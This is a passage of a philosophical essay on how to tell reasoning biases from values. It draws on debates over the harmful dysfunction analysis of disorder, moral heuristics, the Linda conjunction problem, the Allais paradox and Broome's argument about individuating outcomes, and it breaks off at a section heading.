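Defenders of the functional test can accept nearly all of this. Their best reply is that the test detects *malfunction*, which is worth knowing about even if it isn't the same as error. McKay and Dennett, in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, distinguish false beliefs caused by a breakdown in the belief-forming system from those that arise while it is working normally. They argue that some of the second kind, such as an inflated view of oneself, are products of selection. Millikan (2010), in *It is likely misbelief never has a function*, doubts those examples. But the distinction between a broken system and a working one holds even if she is right, and people can draw it without agreeing on what is worth wanting, at least where the system's function is clear.

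The distinction can guide treatment. If a man eats too much sugar because his appetite works as it did for his ancestors, a helper who knows that he wants to lose weight might suggest keeping sweets out of the house. If a tumour is driving his appetite, he needs surgery. Fagerberg and Garson similarly advise doctors not to assume that a patient with delusions has a faulty belief-forming mechanism, since the fault may lie in what the patient sees or hears.

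Malfunction can also be evidence about values. Suppose a careful man of 60 begins giving his savings to strangers, and a scan shows that disease has damaged the part of his brain that restrains impulses. His family has more reason to doubt that the gifts express what he cares about than if he had started giving after a year of reading about poverty. But the scan alone can't show whether they do, because he may have wanted to be generous all his life and been too anxious to do it. To find out, the family would have to consider what he used to say about money and what he says about the gifts on his clearer days.

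## Adding harm: tests that admit a value judgement

A malfunction doesn't always leave someone worse off. The monk whose gland failed in his youth may be glad of it. Jerome Wakefield's *harmful dysfunction analysis* allows for such cases by defining disorder in two parts, one factual and one evaluative. People have a disorder only if some mechanism in them fails to perform its selected function and this failure harms them by the standards of their society.

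Wakefield requires both dysfunction and harm for a disorder. Without the harm requirement, doctors would have to diagnose people who neither suffer nor have any difficulty in living. *Should Behavior Harmful to Others Be a Sufficient Criterion of Mental Disorders?* points out that if harm were enough, doctors could end up diagnosing behaviour merely because their society disliked it.

The harm must also come from the dysfunction itself. *Valuable Harmful Dysfunctions* (Ballesteros and Batalla, 2024) explains this by comparing homosexuality with aphasia, the loss of language after a brain injury. A man with aphasia suffers mostly in his dealings with other people, but because he can't talk to them. A gay man whose neighbours shun him suffers because of their prejudice, so this suffering would not make his orientation a disorder even if some dysfunction had produced it.

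### The 1973 decision

In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its list of mental disorders. The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer, who set out a justification for the change, had reviewed the other conditions on the list and concluded that nearly all of them regularly caused distress or made it hard for people to function socially, whereas many gay people felt and functioned well. *Mental Disorder* reports that he thought it made no sense to insist on "a label of sickness for individuals who insist that they are well".

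Spitzer argued that homosexuality does no significant harm. He never made up his mind about whether it involves a dysfunction, according to *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1* (Wakefield, 2014). Birth control was widespread and the world seemed overpopulated, so society increasingly valued sexual relationships for the satisfaction they bring to both partners rather than for producing children. Two men or two women can have such a relationship, and any harm that remains comes from how other people treat them.

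Some psychiatrists probably voted for the change because they believed that homosexuality was sometimes a disorder but that the official label did gay people too much damage. Spitzer, however, thought the label was wrong, and Wakefield's analysis explains how Spitzer could think so while the biology remained unsettled. Kingma's rival theory also counts gay men as healthy, but on the grounds that they have no dysfunction when compared only with one another.

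Boorse noticed that Spitzer wasn't entirely consistent, because he counted the painful effects of social disapproval as harms when he considered other unusual sexual desires but ignored them in the case of homosexuality. Wakefield accepts this criticism but thinks the central argument survives it. The argument still depends on a judgement about what sexual relationships are for, and Spitzer later described the issue as "a value judgment about heterosexuality". In a society that valued sexual relationships mainly for producing children, psychiatrists who had found a dysfunction could have used the same reasoning to keep homosexuality on the list of disorders.

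### Can a disorder be harmless?

Boorse believes that dysfunction alone is enough for disorder. Wakefield disagrees, and describes several dysfunctions that he says doctors don't call disorders because they do no harm. One is the condition of Mary Mallon, or "Typhoid Mary", a cook in New York in the early 1900s. Typhoid bacteria were multiplying in her gall bladder, but she had no symptoms, and people called her a healthy carrier. She infected many others, several of whom died. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases, ICD-10, lists typhoid carriers in a chapter on factors that influence health, not with the infectious diseases. Doctors tried hard to cure Mallon's condition, so lack of interest doesn't explain why they didn't call it a disorder. Wakefield concludes that a dysfunction has to harm the person who has it, and that harming other people isn't enough.

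In *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, Boorse (2024) replies that the doctors said only that Mallon didn't have typhoid fever. She could still have had some other disease, and her death certificate listed her 24 years as a carrier as a contributing cause. The ICD-10 chapter also includes people who have lost limbs, so it doesn't cover only healthy people. Boorse also doubts that every carrier has a dysfunction. Bacteria that live on a gallstone and damage no cells may be no more of a malfunction than the bacteria in everyone's gut. These replies weaken Wakefield's example but don't make it evidence for Boorse's view.

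The two philosophers disagree about *situs inversus* because they disagree about functions. People with this condition have the organs of the chest and abdomen in mirror image, with the heart on the right, often without ill effects. Wakefield says the mechanism that normally positions the organs has failed, but harmlessly. Boorse says that if the usual arrangement doesn't help anyone survive or reproduce, producing it isn't a function, so nothing has failed.

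Boorse's own examples are more damaging. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system attacks insulin-making cells for years, and the classic symptoms appear only after more than 90% of the cells are gone. Someone who has lost 85% may feel fine, but it would be odd to call that person healthy. Wakefield and Jordan Conrad offered a possible answer in 2020 by defining harm in terms of a dysfunction's typical effects in standard circumstances, although Boorse quotes a passage from the same paper that makes harmful symptoms the test. Neil Feit, commenting on the paper in the University at Buffalo's *Harm as a necessary component of the concept of medical disorder* (2020), worries that counting potential harm turns many more dysfunctions into disorders. Wakefield would then have fewer harmless dysfunctions to cite against Boorse.

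Wakefield has a tiny red dot on his abdomen, where a capillary grew the wrong way. Considering typical effects doesn't help with this case. Wakefield says no one would seriously consider the dot a disorder. Boorse answers that ICD-10 lists such dots under diseases of the circulatory system, and that an encyclopedia of skin disorders includes them but calls them harmless. If doctors can speak of harmless disorders without contradicting themselves, harm isn't part of what they mean by "disorder".

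That is a point about medical vocabulary, and it matters less to someone deciding whom to treat. Boorse agrees that people can add values to his factual concept of disease to get "harmful disease" or "disease that insurance should cover". A helper can do the same with faults of reasoning. Suppose a small stroke makes a retired man underestimate how long ago he saw each film he remembers, and neither he nor anyone else cares. Whether we call this a harmless bias or no bias at all, nobody has a reason to retrain him.

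### Whose idea of harm?

Wakefield's definition refers to social values, and societies can be prejudiced. Russell Powell and Eric Scarffe therefore proposed that a disease is a dysfunction that is, or would be, "properly disvalued", meaning that there must be good moral reasons for judging it negatively. In *Response to commentaries on Powell/Scarffe feature article*, Powell and Scarffe (2019) say that this guards against pernicious classifications. Havi Carel objected that people are bound to disagree about the reasons. Powell and Scarffe answer that ethicists can still check an argument's facts and logic. Such checks would expose many bad arguments, but two people can agree on all the facts, reason correctly, and still give different weight to family loyalty.

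Wakefield and Conrad (2019), in *Does the harm component of the harmful dysfunction analysis need rethinking?*, reply that Powell and Scarffe have misinterpreted the analysis. Ballesteros and Batalla report that, for Wakefield and Conrad, harm depends on standards from the culture's system of values, not on how a patient or a doctor feels. Wakefield has since called it "absurd" to treat a society's current opinions as final, because he has in mind values that people have examined and argued over. He doesn't appeal to values that hold for every culture, since he doubts, at least for now, that they can be found. Wakefield can therefore correct a society that misapplies its own values, whereas Powell and Scarffe can also correct one whose values are bad.

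Ballesteros and Batalla argue that even a harmful dysfunction can be worth keeping. Jean Améry, a philosopher who survived Auschwitz, rejected the diagnosis psychiatrists usually gave camp survivors. He admitted that his resentment kept him from looking to the future and that his sense of time was in some way disordered. But as West Germany grew rich and the public urged victims to move on, he held on to his resentment so that the people responsible would have to face what they had done.

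Perhaps nothing in Améry had malfunctioned. Wakefield and Allan Horwitz have argued that long and severe distress can be a normal response to trauma, although they expect people to recover eventually. But suppose that some mechanism for recovery had failed in him. His resentment would then be a dysfunction that made his life worse, and therefore a disorder under the harmful dysfunction analysis. It would also be one of the things he cared about most, and a doctor who cured it would relieve his pain by removing a moral stand.

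### Normativism and its problem of scope

Full normativists don't require a dysfunction. *Wherein is the concept of disease normative?* summarises Chris Megone's view that a disease is whatever threatens a flourishing human life, and that such a life includes following the right values. Other normativists say that a disease is bad because it disables people or stops them from acting.

The philosopher Bill Fulford argues that even a diagnosis of heart failure involves a value judgement, which we overlook because nearly everyone shares the value. *Normative preconditions for the assessment of mental disorder* quotes his comparison of hearts with strawberries and of minds with pictures. People mostly agree about what makes a strawberry good, but they disagree about pictures, just as they disagree about desire, belief and sexuality. Fulford's point would explain why the anchored bid for chocolates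 looks like a plain error and the mother's choice of boat doesn't. On his view we apply values to both, but hardly anyone thinks two random digits ought to affect a price.

Normativists needn't deny that diseases have a physical reality. In *The Social Construction of “Disease”*, the psychiatrist Awais Aftab discusses a 2019 paper by Shane Glackin, who accepts that whether someone has leukaemia is an objective fact. Glackin holds that values determine whether leukaemia counts as a disease. People cure nobody by changing their minds about that, just as psychiatrists changed nobody's desires when they removed homosexuality from their list of disorders in 1973. Glackin also thinks a society can be wrong to call something a disease. A society that applied the label to left-handedness would be making a moral mistake, as would one that allowed slavery.

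Normativists have more trouble with the many bad conditions that aren't disorders. *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis* lists illiteracy, grief, the pain of childbirth, unwanted pregnancy and sleep, which leaves nearly everyone half paralysed and sometimes hallucinating for a third of their lives. Illiteracy can be as much of a handicap as dyslexia, yet only dyslexia is a disorder, so being bad can't be enough to make a condition a disorder.

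Some normativists add further conditions. Lawrie Reznek requires a disease to be abnormal and involuntary, and to need medical treatment. Glackin lets values decide whether a condition needs treatment, too. In one simple version of his view, a disease is a condition that society generally regards as undesirable and demanding sympathy and medical help. Critics object that this is backwards, because calling something a disease is supposed to explain why doctors should treat it. Glackin replies that we couldn't infer what doctors ought to do even from a purely factual concept of disease.

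That may be a good enough answer for medicine, but it doesn't help anyone tell biases from values. If a bias is a disposition that we regard as undesirable and in need of correction, then any value we disapprove of and want to change is a bias. A patriotic family of soldiers and their pacifist son could each call the other's values a bias. On Megone's definition, whichever side has the wrong values might even count as ill.

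### Diagnosing disobedience

In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright described a disease he called drapetomania, which supposedly made enslaved people run away. *Mental Disorder* mentions it alongside sluggish schizophrenia, the Soviet diagnosis for dissidents. Slaveholders regarded running away as undesirable and wanted a remedy for it. On some versions of normativism, drapetomania would have been a real disease if enough doctors had agreed with Cartwright. Kukla (2022) reports in *What Counts as a Disease, and Why Does It Matter?* that Tristram Engelhardt took diseases to be whatever the institution of medicine recognises as diseases. He accepted that masturbation really was a disease when doctors treated it as one.

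Glackin can say that the slaveholders' values were wrong and that their diagnosis was therefore wrong. This is true, but it would have persuaded only people who already rejected those values. Wakefield can add that running away from captivity doesn't require any mechanism to fail, and that the supposed harm fell on the slaveholder. A critic in 1851 could have asked Cartwright which part of the runaway had stopped working, without first winning the argument about slavery. A factual requirement doesn't fully protect against bad diagnoses, since a doctor can always claim that something hidden has gone wrong, but he then has to say what it is, and other people can look for it.

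### A harm test for reasoning

A hybrid test for reasoning would be:

*A disposition to reason or choose in some way is a bias if it comes from a mechanism that fails at its selected function, and if this failure harms the person.*

Because the hybrid test requires both a failure of function and harm, adding harm can only shorten the functional test's list of biases. If the functional test doesn't count the student's inflated bid as a bias, the hybrid test doesn't either, however much money he loses. The harm requirement is useful for cases like the monk's, where something has failed but the person is content.

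The person concerned is the obvious one to judge the harm, but a malfunction that affects a decision can also affect the person's opinion of it. The man of 60 who gives his savings to strangers after brain damage may be delighted with the results. His family can't easily tell whether his delight shows that the gifts do him no harm or is another effect of the damage.

If society decides what counts as harm, whether a person has a disorder depends on where they live. The monk has a disorder in a country that pities celibacy, but is fortunate in one that honours it. Fagerberg (2023), reviewing a book about Wakefield's work, notes that Rachel Cooper has challenged his reliance on what society disvalues. Kukla describes Deaf parents who regard their child's deafness as part of an identity, and insurance companies that classify deafness as a disease for the sake of people who want treatment. Kukla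 thinks neither group is simply wrong, because they use the concept of disease for different purposes. A helper can't always accept both views, since the child will either have treatment or not.

The makers of an AI system could also decide what counts as harm, and to some extent they already do whenever they choose what it should warn people about. Kukla observes that drug companies find it easier to market a drug if they present it as treating a disease. A company that earns commission from its shopping assistant has a similar reason to describe customers' reluctance to spend as loss aversion. Even honest makers would have to decide whether losing money is worse for people than losing an evening with friends, and their decision would affect everyone who used the system.

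### Partiality towards one's own child

Under the hybrid test, the mother who steers towards her daughter's boat isn't biased. Her love hasn't malfunctioned, and saving her daughter doesn't harm the mother. We could change the test to include harm to others, so that the strangers' deaths count against her, but she still wouldn't count as biased, because no mechanism would have failed.

This result doesn't answer the impartialist, who said that she owed the strangers as much as she owed her daughter, not that she was malfunctioning or had hurt herself. Suppose that a head injury has destroyed a father's special attachment to his daughter, and he goes to the strangers because there are more of them. Something in him has failed and he has lost his daughter as a result, so his impartiality counts as a bias under the test, though it wouldn't if he were a healthy philosopher who left his daughter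 on principle. The impartialist would say that both men did the right thing.

The test also gives the wrong result for ordinary favouritism. Suppose a head teacher awards the school's music scholarship to her own son, although another child plays better. Most people would call this bias. Yet her love is working just as the mother's is, and the award harms neither her nor her son. People who condemn her but not the mother think a head teacher owes every applicant a fair hearing, whereas a parent in an emergency may put her own child first. This is a moral judgement about what each role requires, and no discovery about the two women's brains could replace it.

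Some of the head teacher's partiality may come from a mistaken belief about how well her son plays. A helper could check this by asking a musician to rank anonymous recordings. She might accept that her son came fourth and still want him to have the scholarship. The ranking can correct her opinion of his playing without settling how much favouritism is acceptable.

### Moral intuitions as errors

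The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied the idea of bias to morality in *Moral Heuristics* (2005). He argued that people make moral judgements using rules of thumb that usually work well but lead to mistakes when applied too widely. In one experiment he cited, people chose between two cars. With the first car's air bag, a driver in a serious accident has a 2% chance of dying from the crash. With the second car's air bag, the chance is 1%, plus a 0.01% chance that the air bag itself will kill the driver. Most people preferred the first car, although its total risk is almost twice as high. Sunstein suggested that they were following a rule against betrayals of trust, even though doing so raised their risk of dying.

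Like the male glow-worm's eyes under a street lamp, these rules of thumb may be working normally in the wrong conditions rather than malfunctioning. Sunstein's case against them therefore depends on the harm they do, and several commentators objected that this assumes a moral theory. Matthew Adler pointed out that people who reject act consequentialism, which judges each act by its results alone, may deny that Sunstein's examples are mistakes. David Pizarro and Eric Uhlmann questioned whether psychologists who study moral judgement should use a standard of moral error at all.

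The objection is strongest when people disagree about what is wrong. Sunstein suspected that opponents of emissions trading, in which companies buy permits to pollute, were overextending a sensible rule against paying for permission to do wrong. If trading would reduce pollution more cheaply, an opponent who cares only about clean air has probably made a mistake. But an opponent who believes that nobody should be able to buy the right to pollute may understand the policy fully, and Sunstein would need a moral argument to show them wrong.

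The air bag case looks easier because people who buy air bags presumably want to survive. If a woman chose the first car because she noticed only that the other air bag could kill her, comparing 2% with 1.01% should change her mind. But she might compare the figures and still prefer the first car, because she finds it worse to be killed by a device she bought to protect her. To call her choice a mistake, we would have to argue that she is wrong to care so much about how she dies.

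## Logic, probability and consistency as the standard of error

People make many mistakes that harm nobody and involve no malfunction, such as misjudging the odds in a card game played for no money. Psychologists who study bias therefore seldom ask what a mechanism evolved to do or whom an error harms. They take a rule from logic, probability theory or expected utility theory, work out which answers it allows, and look for regular departures from those answers. Logic and probability theory apply to beliefs, and expected utility theory applies to choices with uncertain results. To apply expected utility theory, one gives each possible outcome a number for how much the person wants it, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results for each option. The best option is the one with the highest total.

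The corresponding test would be:

*A disposition to reason or choose in some way is a bias if it regularly leads people to break a rule of logic, probability theory or expected utility theory.*

This test can find errors that nearly everyone makes, because everyone can break the same rule. It also applies to situations our ancestors never faced, such as pensions and chocolate auctions.

### Kelly's account and the choice of a norm

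The test is a special case of what Kelly, in *Bias*, calls the norm-theoretic account, on which a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm. Kishore (2024), in a review of the book, explains that "genuine" excludes norms that are merely conventional or statistical. A host who always serves the cheese before the pudding breaks an English convention, but that doesn't make her biased. Kishore contrasts such conventions with the moral norm against discrimination, which an Uber driver breaks systematically if he accepts every booking except those from black women.

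A helper can use Kelly's account to recognise bias once they know which norms are genuine. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, points out that people who disagree about whether someone is biased often disagree about which norms are genuine. A strict impartialist may call the mother in the boat biased towards her daughter, and she may reply that he is biased against families. Kelly's account explains their disagreement well, but neither of them can use it to show that the other is wrong.

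Johnson defends a neutral account, on which a bias is whatever leads a mind to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. Our visual system, for example, assumes that light comes from above, so some shaded circles on a flat page look like bumps and others like hollows. The assumption is usually right because the sun is overhead, but it would mislead a deep-sea creature lit from below. Johnson accepts that her account needs a further theory to separate good biases from bad ones. Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that many standard cases of bias are not best understood in terms of evidence that fits several conclusions. A helper's task is much the same either way, because it is no easier to know which biases are bad than to know which norms are genuine.

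Rules of logic look like good candidates for genuine norms. If Ann's diary puts her in Leeds and in Paris at noon on the same Tuesday, at least one entry must be false, whatever anyone thinks. But whether Ann has any reason to correct it is a separate question. The philosopher Shackel distinguishes *correctness*, which means meeting a standard, from *directivity*, which concerns what someone ought to do. He reports that the philosopher John Broome draws the same distinction and reserves the word "requirement" for correctness. For example, a chess player who is teaching a child to spot illegal moves may have good reason to move a bishop incorrectly.

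Whether a belief meets a standard of consistency can therefore be a matter of fact. To call a departure from the standard a bias, we also have to claim that the person ought to meet it. The usual reason is that false beliefs get in the way of almost anything people want to do. This reason appeals to what people want, but a monk and a gambler can both accept it, so a helper who relies on it takes sides in very few disputes about how to live.

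Judging error by logic, probability and consistency means taking sides in some disputes about values. A widower may believe that his wife felt no pain when she died, while the hospital's records show that she did. Telling him would make his beliefs more accurate and might make the rest of his life worse. Kishore notes that Kelly allows for conflicts of this general kind, where someone must depart from one norm to comply with another. Nearly everyone has some reason to want true beliefs, but whether that reason outweighs the widower's peace of mind is a question about values.

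### The Linda problem

The best-known use of probability theory as a standard of error is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second option.

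That answer breaks the *conjunction rule*, which can be written

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

If five of 100 women who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, at most five can be feminist bank tellers. As Tversky and Kahneman explain, outside games of chance and random sampling, probability theory only restricts how a person's judgements may relate to one another. It doesn't determine how likely Linda is to work in a bank, but an experimenter can use it to find a mistake without knowing anything about her job.

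Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist", in which case their answer breaks no rule of probability. Tversky and Kahneman tried several versions of the question to exclude this and other misunderstandings.

| Version of the problem | Share who broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 85% of 142 students |
| Rate each statement's probability from 1 to 9 | 82% of 119 students |
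| Rate them, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 57% of 75 students |
| Choose which statement to bet on, to win $10 | 56% of 60 students |
| Rate them, after several statistics courses | 36% of 64 graduate students |

They also gave separate groups lists that each contained only one of the two statements, so that nothing suggested a contrast between them. Participants still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. Doctors made the same error when they ranked a patient's possible symptoms. On average, 91% judged a rare symptom together with a common one to be more probable than the rare symptom alone.

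### How people understand "probable"

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who has long criticised this research, thinks many of these people made no mistake. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, point out that "probable" can mean "plausible" or "credible" in ordinary speech. If the word has its mathematical meaning, nobody needs the description of Linda to answer the question. But listeners usually assume a speaker has told them something for a reason, so they look for a meaning that makes the description useful. A feminist bank teller makes a more credible story about Linda than a bank teller.

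Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students in Munich to explain the German word for "probability", as used in the Linda problem, to someone who didn't know it. Fifteen of the students had broken the conjunction rule, and 12 of those gave no mathematical meaning. In another experiment, some students first judged how typical a bank teller Linda was, which gave them a use for her description. Of these students, 59% then broke the rule, compared with 88% of those who went straight to the question about probability. Among students who thought aloud, the corresponding shares were 27% and 82%. When another 20 students estimated how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, none broke the rule.

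These results show that people can follow the rule when they understand the question as one about numbers, but not that the original answers were all sound. The most common meaning the Munich students gave was "possibility", and it can't be possible for Linda to be a feminist bank teller unless it is possible for her to be a bank teller. Only some of the other meanings, such as how well a job fits Linda's character, would make the popular answer correct.

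One of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments did not use the word "probable". They told students that a die with four green faces and two red ones would be rolled 20 times. Students chose a sequence and would win $25 if it appeared in the rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the beginning. Whenever the longer sequence appears, so does the shorter one, so the shorter one can't be a worse bet. But the longer one has a share of greens closer to the die's, and 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose it. A misunderstanding of "probable" seems unlikely to explain this.

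Gigerenzer also objects that some statisticians apply probability only to repeated events, and Linda is one person. The conjunction rule doesn't depend on rejecting that view. Tversky and Kahneman list several rival systems for measuring uncertainty that differ from standard probability theory but keep this rule. The choice between theories of probability would matter more for other supposed biases, where the theories give different answers.

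A researcher therefore has to decide which question a person was answering before counting the answer as an error. People who give the popular answer may understand "probable" in the ordinary way and reason badly, or understand it differently and reason soundly. Experiments like the one with the die can reduce this difficulty, which is a milder form of the one Armstrong and Mindermann raised about wants and planners.

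Tversky and Kahneman call a judgement a fallacy when most people who make it would accept, after a suitable explanation, that they had made a real error of thought and should have known better. They describe this as a psychological hypothesis, "not as an evaluative epithet". A group of 24 doctors who were told about their own mistakes didn't defend them, and most seemed dismayed. Students were harder to persuade about Linda. When 58 of them compared two arguments, 65% found her resemblance to a feminist more convincing than the fact that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If most people still thought so after a full explanation, their answer would not be a fallacy by this definition, although it would still break the conjunction rule.

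### Cohen's defence of human reasoning

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981) that no experiment could show people to be fundamentally bad at reasoning. We can't prove the basic rules of logic without using logic, so he thought we have to justify them by showing that they fit people's intuitions about particular arguments. A psychologist who wants to describe people's underlying ability to reason, or *competence*, has to start from the same intuitions, much as a linguist works out the grammar of English from what English speakers find acceptable. Cohen concluded that both inquiries lead to the same rules, so human competence can't fall short of them.

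Cohen accepted that people give wrong answers. He attributed some to illusions that interfere with an ability people have, and others to a lack of mathematical education. In the remaining cases, he blamed the experimenters for misapplying the right rule or choosing the wrong one.

Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had already questioned the claim that intuitions justify rules. Many people think that a number is more likely to come up on a fair roulette wheel if it hasn't come up for a while. Some of them accept this as a general principle after thinking about it, and Stich and Nisbett found it in a nineteenth-century logic textbook. If fitting people's intuitions were enough to justify a rule, this one would be justified for them. But it is false of roulette wheels, and someone who accepts worse odds because a number is "due" will lose money in the long run.

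Cohen could answer that these gamblers would drop the principle if they thought about more cases. That may be true of many of them, but the answer becomes less convincing the more help they need from a statistician. One person's intuitions can also conflict. Tversky and Kahneman found that people generally accept the conjunction rule in the abstract but break it when they think about Linda. Cohen's method requires a way to decide which of those intuitions belongs to their competence.

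In their work on individual differences, Stanovich and West found that people who got one reasoning problem wrong were more likely to get others wrong. This also counts against the idea that most errors are lapses, since random lapses should be unrelated from one problem to the next. People with higher scores on ability tests did better on many of the problems, although on some ability made little difference. These results suggest that people differ in how they reason.

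Cohen was right that someone has to choose the rules. For roulette, we can choose by checking which rule predicts the wheel's results, assuming only that a gambler wants accurate predictions. We can't test a rule about which risks to take in this way.

### The Allais choices

The statistician Leonard Savage presented the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, which is the easiest way to see that the choices Allais described conflict with expected utility theory.

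| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. Tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million under both A and B, and nothing under both C and D. If we cover the last column, which shows these tickets, A looks exactly like C, and B exactly like D. The independence axiom therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D as well.

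The algebra gives the same result. Let u(x) stand for the utility of winning x million dollars. Preferring A to B means that

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring D to C means that

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) leaves

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

No utilities can satisfy both inequalities, however much or little someone cares about the extra $4 million.

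The case for independence is that a ticket should affect a choice only if the choice affects what the ticket pays. Somebody who holds ticket 57 gets the same prize from A as from B, so she has no reason to consider that ticket when choosing.

The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects this argument in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Tickets 12 to 100 affect what the whole gamble is like, because they complete a guarantee in option A but not in option C. She thinks a person may reasonably care about such features. In her theory, utilities represent how much people want each outcome, probabilities represent how likely they think it is, and a third element represents how much weight they give to a chance of doing better than the worst outcome. She holds that people can rationally differ in this weight, as they can in their tastes.

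Suppose a cautious woman gives a chance p of doing better the weight p², and that nothing is worth 0 to her, $1 million is worth 1, and $5 million is worth 1.3. Option A is worth 1. Option B gives her a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of a further improvement worth 0.3, so its value is

0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.3 = 0.9831.

She therefore prefers A. Option C is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and option D is worth 0.10² × 1.3 = 0.013, so she prefers D. With the same utilities, an expected utility maximizer would choose B and D.

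Buchak acknowledges that a person who follows her theory will sometimes turn down free information before making a decision, which looks odd in someone trying to get what she wants. Defenders of expected utility theory regard this as a sign that something has gone wrong. Others, including Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, conclude that rational agents need not comply with it. The two sides agree about every prize and probability but disagree about whether someone may care about a guarantee in itself, so anyone who uses independence to detect errors has already taken a position on what is worth caring about.

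### Broome's argument from describing outcomes

One can also defend the Allais choices without giving up expected utility theory. A woman who picks option B and draws ticket 1 gets nothing after turning down a certain million, and she may regret it bitterly. If she picks D and draws ticket 1, she also gets nothing, but she would probably have won nothing anyway. If these are different outcomes, the algebra no longer produces a contradiction. With the utilities above, both Allais choices maximise expected utility if getting nothing with regret has a utility below −2.

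Sometimes nearly everyone accepts a finer description of this kind. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, repeats an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest picks a large apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but she picks the small apple over the large one, to leave the large one for her host. Her choices seem circular, but they are not if we count taking the large apple and leaving the host a small one as a different outcome from just having a large apple.

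John Broome saw that this remedy works too well. His example in *Weighing Goods* (1991) is Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But if the choice is between home and the mountains, he picks the mountains, because staying at home would look cowardly. Broome's argument, which Mamou reconstructs, runs roughly as follows:

1. Rational preferences are *transitive*: a person who prefers one thing to a second and the second to a third must prefer the first to the third.
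2. Maurice seems to break this rule, but he can say that staying at home when he could have gone to Rome differs from staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering.
3. If every difference may count, anyone can make any set of choices consistent in the same way, and transitivity rules nothing out.
4. For transitivity to rule anything out, there must be a limit on which differences count. We can refuse to treat two outcomes as distinct unless it is rational to prefer one to the other, or we can treat them as distinct but require people to be indifferent between them unless some difference justifies a preference.
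5. Either limit implies that some preferences are irrational in themselves.
6. Someone who thinks that no preference is irrational in itself therefore can't say that consistency limits what people may choose.

In the third step, we describe each holiday together with the one Maurice turned down for it, so that his three choices involve six different outcomes. For example, he picks home-instead-of-Rome over Rome-instead-of-home. Transitivity applies only when the same outcome appears in more than one comparison, and here none does. Similarly, a student who preferred to bet on the feminist bank teller could say that winning $10 by guessing Linda's character is better than winning it by guessing only her job.

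The fourth step brings in a judgement about what matters. We let the dinner guest count politeness because we think politeness is worth caring about. We hesitate over regret, since some people think a rational person would ignore it and others think it is as real a harm as a headache. Hardly anyone would let a buyer count the last two digits of a social security number. Bids of $9 for milk chocolate after a high number and $7 after a low one are inconsistent only if the woman at the auction is buying the same thing both times. Ariely and colleagues assert that she is when they use the phrase "normatively irrelevant".

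### The Humean reply

Broome attacks a view named after David Hume, who thought that a person could choose "the destruction of the whole world" over a scratched finger without going against reason. A moderate Humean holds that a preference can be irrational only if it rests on a false belief or conflicts with the person's other preferences. Broome thinks this position is unstable. In a passage that Mamou quotes, he concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean", where an extreme Humean allows any preferences at all.

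A natural reply is to let the person decide which differences count. James Dreier suggests asking Maurice whether he cares how staying at home compares with the mountaineering he turned down. If he does, his choices are rational, and if he just hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, they are not. Dreier's more exact test is whether Maurice would rather stay at home, having turned down only Rome, than go mountaineering. Maurice can never face that choice, because when mountaineering is on offer, staying at home means turning it down, but he might still have a preference.

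Mamou objects that Dreier looks for the explanation in one particular kind of preference. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice because visiting Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. Her choices seem as reasonable as his, yet she may have no such preference. Dreier could ask about every such comparison, but Mamou thinks it implausible that people must work through a long list of impossible choices to show that they are rational.

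Mamou's own defence of the Humean is simpler. Decision theory assumes that the description of a choice includes everything the person cares about, as Savage required of the situations in his theory. Decision theory then tests whether her preferences are consistent under that description, but it provides no test of whether the description is legitimate. Philip Pettit had also argued that decision theory is incomplete in this way, and he thought our everyday understanding of people's motives should supply what is missing.

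This seems a good Humean answer to Broome. Nobody has to decide whether regret is worth caring about, only whether this woman cares about it, which is a fact about her. But the answer is much less useful to a helper who wants to separate her biases from her values, because the consistency test gives a result only after someone has described her options in terms of what she cares about. Her $9 and $7 bids, for example, conflict unless she likes echoing numbers. In the extreme case, where she wants to do whatever she does, nothing could count against her, and this is one of the absurd pairs Armstrong and Mindermann described.

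A Humean might look for a fact that exposes inconsistency without such a description, and economists often point to a loss of money. Suppose Maurice has a ticket for the mountains. He pays a dollar to exchange it for a ticket to Rome, another dollar to stay at home instead, and a third to go to the mountains after all. He is back where he started and $3 poorer. If he would rather have kept the $3, he can see that he has failed by his own standards. But if he says that the last dollar was a fair price for not looking like a coward, the loss alone doesn't show that he is wrong.

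### What an inconsistency leaves open

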